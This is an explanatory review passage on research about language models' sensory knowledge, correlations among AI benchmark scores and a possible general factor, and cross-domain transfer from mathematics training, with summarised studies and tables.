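A language model trained only on text has no senses. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues compare its task to that of an expedition that reaches a distant planet, finds the inhabitants gone, and has to work out from their library what they could perceive.

A language model trained only on text can learn a lot about the perceptible world, because people write about what they perceive. English writers use both "red" and "orange" for fires, sunsets and autumn leaves, and seldom use "green" for any of them. A model predicts the next word better if it treats "red" and "orange" as similar, so it can learn some of the relations between colours even from passages that are not about colour. Its training text will also include plenty of material that describes colour explicitly,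 such as paint catalogues and optics textbooks.

Marjieh and colleagues asked three of OpenAI's GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of sensory stimuli presented as text. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The best model's correlation with human ratings was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the sounds of different instruments. The result for consonants was about as high as possible, because two halves of the human raters correlated with each other at only 0.46. The models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do.

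The highest correlations call for some caution because they are all for qualities that people can write as numbers. The prompts gave colours as web colour codes, which are made up of the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour, so a model could compare two colours by something like arithmetic. Instrument names contain no such numbers, and the models did worst with them.

Arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same colour codes and asked for names in Russian, it divided blues into light and dark categories, as Russian speakers do. Since the codes were unchanged, the division must have come from how Russian speakers use words.

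Writing can also mislead a model, because people mention what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Hauptman and colleagues cite research in which smaller language models gave green as the colour of a banana, apparently because writers name a banana's colour more often when it isn't yellow. Larger models rarely make such mistakes, and GPT-4 correctly gives pink as the colour of axolotls, a kind of salamander.

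Hauptman and colleagues also gave their colour-counting task to a text-only version of GPT-4. Its estimates correlated at about 0.50 with those of blind and sighted individuals, which was lower than the correlation between people. Its estimate for scrapbooking tape was far higher than any person's. When asked to explain its estimate for instruction manuals, it began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. Its explanations are therefore poor evidence of whether it reasoned about what makers intend, as blind people seem to, or relied on a huge store of remembered text.

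### Ratings of feelings, senses and movements

The broadest comparison, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), covers about 4,400 words and uses two large collections of human ratings on 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is or how easily people can picture it, aren't tied to a particular sense or movement. Six measure how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, including sensations inside the body. The last five measure how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

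The researchers gave the same instructions to two OpenAI models and two Google models, with one change. When asked how much they experienced "flower" by smelling, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much humans experience it that way.

People disagree about such questions too, so Xu and colleagues used agreement between individual people as the standard. The table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with a person less than another person would:

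| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory (of 7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensory (of 6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (of 5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues also compared how people and models group words, for example whether "pasta" is closer to "noodles" than to "roses". Here the decline in agreement with people from non-sensory to sensory to movement ratings was less regular. OpenAI's models were only slightly worse on the sensory dimensions than on the non-sensory ones, but much worse on movement. Google's models were much worse on the sensory dimensions than on the non-sensory ones, but no worse on movement than on the sensory ones.

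They suggest that the results on movement are poor either because people seldom describe their movements in writing or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The difference matters for the third premise. If the only problem is that writers leave movement out, a developer could commission detailed descriptions of how people open jars and climb ladders, and the gap should shrink. If the knowledge depends on having a body, more text would not help much. The ratings cannot show which explanation is right.

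All four models date from 2023 or soon after, and later results are mixed. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models' sensory ratings were closer to people's. But GPT-4o, one of the larger models, gave higher ratings than people did for hearing, touch and sensations inside the body.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of 21 models that focuses on abstract concepts, challenges the idea that models have difficulty only with the senses and movement. The researchers repeated two experiments in which people list the properties a concept brings to mind, and found a large and consistent gap between the models and people. But they also cite studies in which models came close to people's ratings of feelings and senses. A model may therefore give a human-like answer when asked directly what people feel or sense, but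 not use that knowledge unprompted. The researchers also found features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside Google's Gemma models, which suggests that these models had learned some of the missing information.

### What training on images adds

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. In an earlier version of their work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), Xu and colleagues reported that the correlation with human ratings of visual experience was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4.

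To see whether images were responsible for GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, the researchers checked which dimensions had improved. The improvement was greatest on dimensions closely related to vision in people's ratings, such as how easy something is to picture and how much people experience it by touch. How closely a dimension was related to vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in improvement between dimensions, but only 26 percent for Gemini and PaLM.

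If images caused these gains, seeing objects improved the model's knowledge of how they feel. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI has not published. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage was about the same for colour as for pitch, taste and consonants, and they attributed it to better training on text. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, produced results comparable to GPT-4's. If the results were also comparable on the visual dimensions, a model can reach GPT-4's level without images.

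### Visual skills that come from text

Researchers can better separate the effects of text and images by training the models themselves. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in more than 100 experiments in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They first trained language models on different mixtures of text, then connected each model to a vision encoder, a network that converts images into numbers. They gave all the models in a comparison the same further training on images and questions, so any difference in how well the models answered questions about pictures had to come from the text.

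Text-trained models had some visual ability before this second stage. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models wrote programs that drew objects and whole scenes. Ordinary vision systems trained on these drawings then worked on real photographs.

In Han and colleagues' experiments, text about how things look helped at first, but a small amount was enough. Adding code, mathematics and scientific writing kept improving the results until they made up about three quarters of the training text. In a finer search, the best mixture was about 60 percent reasoning and 15 percent visual description. A model could therefore get better at answering questions about pictures by training on text that hardly mentions anything visible.

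The benefit was mainly for questions that require reasoning about an image, such as visual puzzles or problems with scientific diagrams. It appeared with three different vision encoders. Recognising what is in an image depended more on the encoder and the later training on images. Across 105 models, scores on the two more perceptual groups of tests correlated at 0.37, and scores on the two groups that need more reasoning correlated at 0.33. Perception scores had almost no correlation with reasoning scores. This supports a mixed view, in which the same reasoning ability is used for both text and images but perception needs its own training.

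The effects were small. In the search for the best mixture, average scores varied only between 30.7 and 32.7 percent. When the researchers asked for explanations, the proportion that were logically sound rose from 4.5 percent with no code in the text to 9.5 percent when all of the text was code, so even the better model usually failed to give one. Some of the improvement may also have come from guessing, because Han and colleagues showed that models can answer some visual questions from the wording alone. All the pictures were still images, which cannot test whether a model can predict how a falling cup will move.

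### Ratings and handling objects

None of these results measures whether a system can act on an object. In Xu and colleagues' study, the rating for "cup" on the hand and arm dimension is a single number, which doesn't specify where to hold the cup, how firmly, or what to do when it starts to slip. A developer could train a model on a few thousand human ratings until it predicted the remaining ratings almost perfectly, without making it any better at picking things up.

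A poor match with human ratings is equally weak evidence that a system cannot act. A good plumber might give odd ratings of how much people experience "pipe" with the torso, and a robot could learn to carry cups by practice without having any words for what it does.

Studies of blind people don't fill this gap, because blind people handle objects all the time. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people represented words with silent gestures. Blind people used fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't usually handle, but not for objects that people do usually handle. For "banana", people in both groups might begin by pretending to peel one, an action the blind participants had learned with their hands.

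Text can also be a very inefficient substitute for experience. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, and little of that text is likely to be about grip. Testing the third premise for physical skill would require two robots with the same cameras and hands. One would learn about force and friction only from text, the other would practise, and both would then handle objects that were new to them.

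## Whether AI benchmark scores rise and fall together

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and their scores correlate more strongly than people's scores on mental tests. Researchers found this using factor analysis, as psychologists do with people's test scores, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. The result supports the one-capacity view less than it seems to, because almost all of the benchmarks are written questions about knowledge, mathematics and code, and developers try to improve their models at all of these at once.

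### From three factors to one

An early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), compared 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023 on 27 text tasks. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82 percent of the variance. A comprehension factor covered tasks such as summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage, and a reasoning factor covered mathematics problems and abstract patterns. The third was skill at predicting the next word. The factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51.

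Twenty-nine models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the scores poorly, although a second statistical method gave similar results. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on a scale where the average is zero. The next best model scored 1.04, and most of the others scored below zero.

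Burnell and colleagues found one sign that abilities can interfere with each other, as Gopnik claims. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting the next word. However, this trade-off is between answering a user's question and imitating ordinary text, not between two of the four domains.

A much larger sample produced a strong general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) began with 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They used 12 tests of everyday reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance.

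Ilić and Gignac expected four group factors below the general factor, but that statistical model gave impossible results, including negative variances. The version that worked had only one group factor, which combined knowledge and reading. Mathematics had no factor of its own, and a set of mathematics questions had the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.96. Among the AI models tested, being good at mathematics was almost the same as being good at the whole set of tests.

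AI test scores correlate more strongly than people's partly because some of the AI tests have thousands of questions. This makes their scores very reliable, and reliable scores correlate more strongly. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The tests were also unusually alike, since none measured spatial ability. But even the verbal parts of the Wechsler tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so neither explanation seems to account for the whole difference.

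*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even stronger general factor among 156 models. It used ten benchmarks that developers commonly report, covering graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, long documents and following instructions. A single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading of at least 0.77 on it.

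Burnell and colleagues found three factors and later analyses found one, but this does not show that models have become more unified. The earlier study included tests of next-word prediction, which the later analyses left out. Its sample also mixed models trained to follow instructions with models that had only learned to predict text, and that difference in training could have produced a separate factor.

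### The general factor over time

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for changes in the general factor as models improved. For *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, he collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Developers rarely report every benchmark, so 58 percent of the scores were missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough scores to compare, the correlations between all 28 pairs of benchmarks were positive and averaged 0.82.

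His main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all of these five benchmarks:

- MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects
- GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in words
- MATH, a set of competition problems
- HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs
- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions

The first component had an eigenvalue of 4.50 out of a possible 5, so it accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

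Much of that correlation could reflect progress over time. If newer models do better on every benchmark, any two benchmarks will correlate. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. A model released in 2024 then counted as good at mathematics only if it scored above the trend for its release date. All ten correlations remained positive, and the first component still accounted for 77 percent of the variance. However, a straight line cannot remove all of the shared progress, because scores rise more slowly as they approach 100 percent.

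He also divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using the benchmarks above without GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Number of models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the figures as a rise and fall. He argues that in 2023 every laboratory was building larger versions of much the same model, so all abilities improved together. Laboratories then began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length before answering.

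The last figure cannot support this story, and he describes it as unconfirmed. He shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real connection between benchmarks, to see what chance alone would produce. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component of the shuffled scores reached 64 percent in about one shuffle in twenty. Chance would produce such a figure more often with only four models. In every sample large enough to test, the first component of the unshuffled scores exceeded the chance level, and a second component never did.

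The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 percent, is somewhat better supported. With all five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the first component also fell, from 92 to 77 percent. But average scores rose from 59 to 80 percent between those periods. As models approach the top of a benchmark, their scores differ less, and correlations usually shrink when the range narrows, as they do in studies that test only university students. The first component could therefore have fallen because the benchmarks had become too easy.

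### Reasoning and execution

Krakauer next removed the first component and checked which correlations remained. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and he calls them a reasoning cluster. GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.53, and he calls them an execution cluster because both require carrying out a procedure step by step. Correlations between the clusters were strongly negative, reaching −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain one kind of ability at the expense of another.

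The negative correlations are weak evidence of a trade-off, because removing the first component makes most of them inevitable. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to that component, so it is close to a model's average score. Removing it leaves the differences between each score and the model's own average, which must sum to zero. If a model is above its average in mathematics, it must be below it somewhere else. When five such differences vary equally, their correlations average −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. Krakauer found an average of −0.24.

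The positive correlations within the clusters are more informative, but only one cluster was stable. From the second period to the third, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while the correlation between GSM8K and HumanEval fell only from 0.41 to 0.32.

The clusters also do not match the domains. GSM8K and MATH both test mathematics, yet they belong to different clusters. Difficulty may explain this better than subject matter. GSM8K and HumanEval are the easier benchmarks, and models came close to full marks on them while still scoring much lower on MATH and GPQA Diamond. Two easy benchmarks would then have similar score histories even if they tested skills with little in common.

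### Date, size and training

Release date is one of several factors that could make scores correlate without a shared capacity. Another is size, since larger models tend to do better on most tests. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values in its network.

Kearns (2025) examined the effect of size more closely in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The thesis covers 4,395 models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that ranges from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between scores on the sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Size therefore explains some of the positive manifold, but much of it remains.

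Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. In a conventional factor analysis of the scores, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tests shared. Kearns's preferred analysis included each model's size and allowed scores to rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. It found three factors in place of the large one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 percent.

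But another version in the thesis used the curve but not size, and its three main factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent. The curve, not size, seems to have broken up the large factor. The analysis also allowed the factors to correlate, so a general factor could still underlie them, as in Thurstone's later work on people. The number of factors evidently depends on a technical choice about how to scale the scores.

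Removing the effect of size may also be a mistake. If larger networks reason better in general, subtracting what size predicts also subtracts some of the capacity that the researchers are looking for. The subtraction is justified if larger networks merely have room for more separate skills, but researchers cannot tell from benchmark scores alone which is true.

Overlapping training data create a similar problem. Most developers train their models on much the same internet text, which contains law, medicine, algebra and computer code. A developer that uses more of this text, or filters it better, gives its model more of every subject. Scores in law and algebra will then rise together whether or not learning algebra helps a model with law.

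Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and competitors watch, and can design models to do well on them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that this doesn't happen with psychological tests, since nobody designs people to do well on them. A laboratory that can afford practice problems in mathematics can usually afford programming exercises too, so its models' scores in both can rise together. The skills of the invented robot clerks correlated for the same reason. Some training text also contains the test questions, which can raise a score without improving any ability.

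These results don't rule out a general capacity in AI models. The correlations that remained after Krakauer removed the time trend, and after Kearns removed model size, are what we would expect if models had one general capacity, but also if some laboratories were better than others at everything they tried. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to change a model's training in one subject and measure how its performance changes in another.

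### What the benchmarks leave out

A factor analysis can separate two abilities only if its tests measure both. If the psychologist with the four invented tests had given only the vocabulary and reading tests, she would have found one factor and had no reason to suspect another for shapes. The sets of AI benchmarks have the same weakness for physical and social reasoning. The table lists the closest thing to a test of each in the five analyses.

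| Analysis | Closest to a physical test | Closest to a social test |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Choosing how a written everyday scene continues | Recognising toxic comments |
| Ilić and Gignac | Choosing how a written everyday scene continues | Questions on business ethics |
| Kearns | Following written accounts of objects changing places | Detecting sarcasm |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (main five benchmarks) | None | None |
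| Haznitrama and colleagues | None | Conversations with a simulated customer |

In one of the everyday scenes, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The model has to choose the most plausible next event from four options, and the right answer is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. This requires some knowledge of dogs, water and people, but a model can get that knowledge from text, and the task doesn't require it to physically handle a dog.

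The benchmark with a simulated customer is closer to a real social test, because the model has to respond to what the customer says and does. Its loading on the general factor was 0.82, similar to several written exams. This is a little evidence that scores on one kind of social task rise and fall with scores on the other benchmarks. But the customer has a definite problem, and a program can check whether it was solved, which is rarely possible when a friend is upset. No benchmark in the five analyses required a model to handle a physical object.

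Results with pictures suggest how much the findings might change with a wider set of tests. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models from 2025 several psychological tests, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and chooses the missing piece. One version used strings of characters and another used pictures. Psychologists regard Raven's matrices as one of the best measures of fluid reasoning in people, so scores should follow the general factor closely.

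On the picture version, the models' scores barely correlated (0.09) with their averages on standard benchmarks. Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, solved 49 percent of the puzzles, compared with 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for GPT-5. People average 81 percent. Guessing gives 12.5 percent, and several models scored not far above that, so chance strongly affected their order. With at most ten models, the true correlation could be considerably higher. Newer models may also read pictures much better. But the result shows that a strong general factor among written tests need not extend to a test that depends on sight, even when the reasoning is supposed to be the same.

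Haznitrama and colleagues used a set of psychological tests, most of which also had picture versions. Average scores across all the tests correlated with scores on the standard benchmarks at 0.86. Scores can therefore still rise and fall together when tests include pictures, and models may have a particular difficulty perceiving the figures in Raven's matrices.

### One scale or two

Despite these gaps, forecasters often need a single number for a model's overall level. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks by assuming that a model's expected score on each one is

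1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates all of these values together from the available scores. This allows it to compare an old model with a new one that never took the same benchmarks, provided that other models link them.

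Each model has only one value of *C*, so a single scale is built into the index from the start. Suppose that two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in handling objects, are equally difficult and equally sharp. A model that scores 50 percent on both fits the formula exactly. A model that scores 90 percent in mathematics and 10 percent with objects does not fit it, but the best single value of *C* is the same for both models, and the difference between them counts as error. A steady rise in the index is therefore evidence of progress on its benchmarks, but not evidence that one capacity is responsible.

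Epoch AI's essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to models' scores and found a large general component, followed by a smaller one that mainly set Anthropic's Claude models apart. Compared with other models at a similar overall level, Claude models were better at carrying out tasks with software tools and worse at mathematics and vision.

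This second dimension puts mathematics and vision on the same side, so it does not match a division between abstract and physical reasoning. It seems to follow Anthropic's priorities, and might have been different if the company had spent more on mathematics and less on software tools. Still, it shows that a developer can improve some abilities ahead of others, which would be harder if every improvement came from a single capacity. The essay leaves open whether the large general component comes from skills that carry over between tasks or from developers working on every benchmark at once.

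### Measuring one system at a time

All of these methods need a population of models, and the result depends on which models are in it. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure that needs only one system. It starts from the idea that a system with limited resources cannot solve everything, so a general system is one that solves nearly all tasks up to some level of difficulty.

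Researchers first have to give every task a difficulty, *h*, and find the proportion of tasks that the system solves at each level, *p*(*h*). The system's capability is the area under this curve. Its spread measures how gradually the curve falls from success to failure:

spread² = 2 ∫ *h* *p*(*h*) d*h* − capability².

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. A system that solved every task up to a certain difficulty and none above it would have a spread of zero and therefore infinite generality.

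In an invented example, a generalist solves every task up to difficulty 4, half of those between 4 and 6, and nothing harder. A specialist solves half of the tasks at every level up to 10 and nothing harder, perhaps because half of the tasks are mathematics and it can do only mathematics. Both have a capability of 5, but the generalist has a spread of 1 and a generality of 1, while the specialist has a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2, a difference that an average score would not show.

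The measure avoids several of the problems with factor analysis. A model's generality does not change when a developer releases a larger model, and does not depend on whether other models' scores rise together. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that capability and generality do not always go together in individuals.

However, the measure still needs a wide range of tasks and a common scale of difficulty for them. Researchers would have to decide whether clearing a stranger's kitchen is harder than proving a particular theorem. If they based difficulty on how often people fail, the kitchen would rank near the bottom, and a model that could prove the theorem but not clear the kitchen would have low generality. If they based it on how much computation or training a machine needs, the kitchen might rank near the top, and the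 same model could look quite general up to the level of difficulty it had reached.

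## Whether training in one domain improves the others

Language models trained on mathematics often get better at programming and science questions too, although the same training can make them worse at other tasks. People who practise chess, music or memory exercises improve little at other tasks. Training experiments test transfer directly, which correlations between benchmark scores cannot do. They provide fairly good evidence of transfer between mathematics and related subjects, but much less evidence that training in mathematics improves social or physical reasoning.

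### What a training experiment can rule out

In a training experiment, researchers give an existing model extra training in only one domain, such as mathematics, and test it in another, such as programming, before and after. The network's size and original training text stay the same, so if the programming score clearly rises, the extra training caused the rise.

That still does not show that mathematical skill carried over. A model trained only to predict text may produce the right answer but keep writing after it, or put it where the scoring program does not check. Training on any task with a fixed answer format can correct these faults and raise scores on many tests at once. A good control is therefore a copy of the same model trained on something else. *GlyphBench* (2026) does this by training copies of one small model on games, mathematics or code and then giving them the same reasoning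 test.

Experiments on people need a similar precaution, because people in a training programme may expect to improve and try harder. Researchers can compare them with an active control group, which does another absorbing activity, instead of a passive control group, which carries on as usual.

### Chess, music and schooling

Psychologists call it far transfer when practising one ability improves another that has little in common with it. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training. On average, the training had small to moderate effects on cognitive and academic skills. According to *Your move*, a study of chess and mathematics scores, Sala and Gobet's analysis of chess covered 24 studies, with 2,788 young people who learned chess and 2,433 who did not. The chess pupils scored 0.34 standard deviations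 higher, which would put the average chess pupil ahead of about 63 percent of the comparison group.

Sala and Gobet found smaller effects in better-designed experiments. Their later review, *Cognitive Training*, reports that far transfer was close to zero in comparisons with active control groups. This held for working-memory training, music, video games and games that involve physical exercise. Too few chess studies had active control groups for a firm conclusion, but those few also suggest no far transfer.

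Schooling lasts much longer than a chess course and covers many subjects. In 2015 the psychologist Stuart Ritchie and two colleagues compared people's test scores at age 11 with their scores at about 70. People with more schooling had gained more, but the gains were on particular tests and did not seem to come from an increase in *g*. The researchers could not assign schooling at random, so other differences between people may have contributed to the gains.

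These findings suggest that people don't easily transfer gains from one domain to another, but they aren't evidence against a general capacity, which could serve every domain and still be hard to strengthen by practice.

### Copying solutions and finding them

Researchers can control a model's training far more closely than a child's. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other domains. Whatever their size, models trained by reinforcement learning carried more of their improvement over to other domains than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

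To isolate this difference, the researchers trained copies of one Alibaba model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's solutions, excluding any with wrong answers. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives percentage scores for nine of the 12 tests.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
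|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Conversational questions (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
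| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score on every test, including those with no mathematics. Imitation improved results in science and planning but made them much worse elsewhere, probably because it shifts a model's writing in general towards another model's style, while reinforcement learning adjusts solutions the model already tends to write. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words much less than imitation did.

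They also summarise transfer with an index, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. This index is a poor guide, because a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. A second imitation model, which copied shorter solutions, got worse on two of the four "other reasoning" tests. Its index for that group was still 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the reinforcement-learning model. Almost all of the imitation model's gain came from planning, where its score rose from 10.7 to 69.3.

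That planning gain may be overstated. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on Huan and colleagues' problems, but its planning score before training was 54.3, compared with 10.7 in the earlier test. The difference suggests that the earlier test greatly underestimated the untrained model's planning ability, perhaps because the model was answering in the wrong form. Training still raised the score to 66.1.

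### The same practice with opposite results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also used the mathematics problems to train a Google model, Gemma 3, by reinforcement learning. The two models often changed in opposite directions:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
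| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Use of software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Gemma improved only slightly in mathematics, so it had little new skill to transfer. Unlike the Qwen model, it had already learned to follow instructions, so it had less to gain from learning how to answer. CoQA scores depend on how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer, so a model can score much higher by dropping unnecessary words, even if its reading comprehension hasn't improved.

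The gain on MC-TACO is harder to explain this way. The researchers scored that test by which answers the model gave the highest probability, so the format of its writing did not matter. Qwen seems to have improved at common sense about time after training only on mathematics, but Gemma got worse.

Imitation training again hurt performance more. Both models afterwards scored exactly zero on HaluEval and on another science test. They had presumably stopped answering in the required form, since even random guesses should sometimes be right.

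### Practice in six domains

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on each of six domains, using 3,000 problems per domain. The domains were mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a program will do). Training continued until scores levelled off, which reduced the risk of mistaking better formatting for better reasoning.

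Training in other domains improved performance in mathematics, code and science. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved much less unless the model was trained on them directly. Training in other domains also helped more on easy tests than on hard ones, even within mathematics. A model trained on a mixture of all six domains generally did as well in each domain as a model trained only on that domain, though the mixture contained six times as many problems in total.

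Logic puzzles give the clearest case of a missing skill. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model that another team trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5 percent on the 2024 problems of AIME, a school mathematics competition, but 0.5 percent on zebra puzzles. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model of the same size, starting from the same base model, on all six domains. It scored 34.9 percent on the AIME problems and 45.2 percent on zebra puzzles.

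Two other experiments gave partly conflicting results on puzzles. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), practice in any of four domains improved a small Qwen model's mathematics, but logic and puzzle-solving each improved mainly with practice in that same domain. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training raised average puzzle scores from 9 percent to 24 percent with one set of problems and 21 percent with another. "Puzzles" covers many tasks, some closer to mathematics than others.

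In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, the same mathematics training made programming worse, a case of negative transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that the difficulty of the practice problems can cause such losses. Training mainly on the harder mathematics problems, instead of the full range, raised scores on the 2024 AIME from 15.8 to 21.7 percent but lowered scores on HumanEval, a test of short programs, from 82.3 to 73.1 percent. Programming accuracy collapsed after about 100 training steps. This result is closer to the trade-off between domains that Gopnik's argument depends on, although a different mix of problems avoided most of the loss.

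Transfer can fail even when only the way a problem is written changes. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics or physics problems, written either in ordinary language or in code. After training on mathematics in code, it solved 58.5 percent of mathematics problems in code but only 24 percent in ordinary language. With all problems in ordinary language, it solved 15.5 percent of physics problems after training on mathematics, compared with 47.5 percent after training on physics. The model was tiny by current standards and was trained for only 20 steps, so larger models may do better.

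### From mathematics to other people, and back

None of those six domains involves understanding people. Controlled experiments that train a model on mathematics and then test its social judgement are rare, so the nearest evidence comes from finished models. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared models that reason at length before answering with models that answer more directly, on three tests of theory of mind. HiToM contains stories about nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of beliefs, desires and emotions. These are some of the scores, in percent:

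| Direct model / reasoning model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o3 | 60.7 / 74.7 | 82.2 / 81.7 | 79.7 / 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 / 54.9 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 76.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B without / with reasoning | 55.8 / 48.1 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 67.4 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B without / with reasoning | 58.6 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 75.4 / 77.5 |

The reasoning models did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO, and their results on HiToM were mixed. More reasoning could also lower a model's score. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 percent on HiToM at its lowest setting for reasoning effort and 69.3 percent at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in mathematics and code does not fully transfer to theory of mind.

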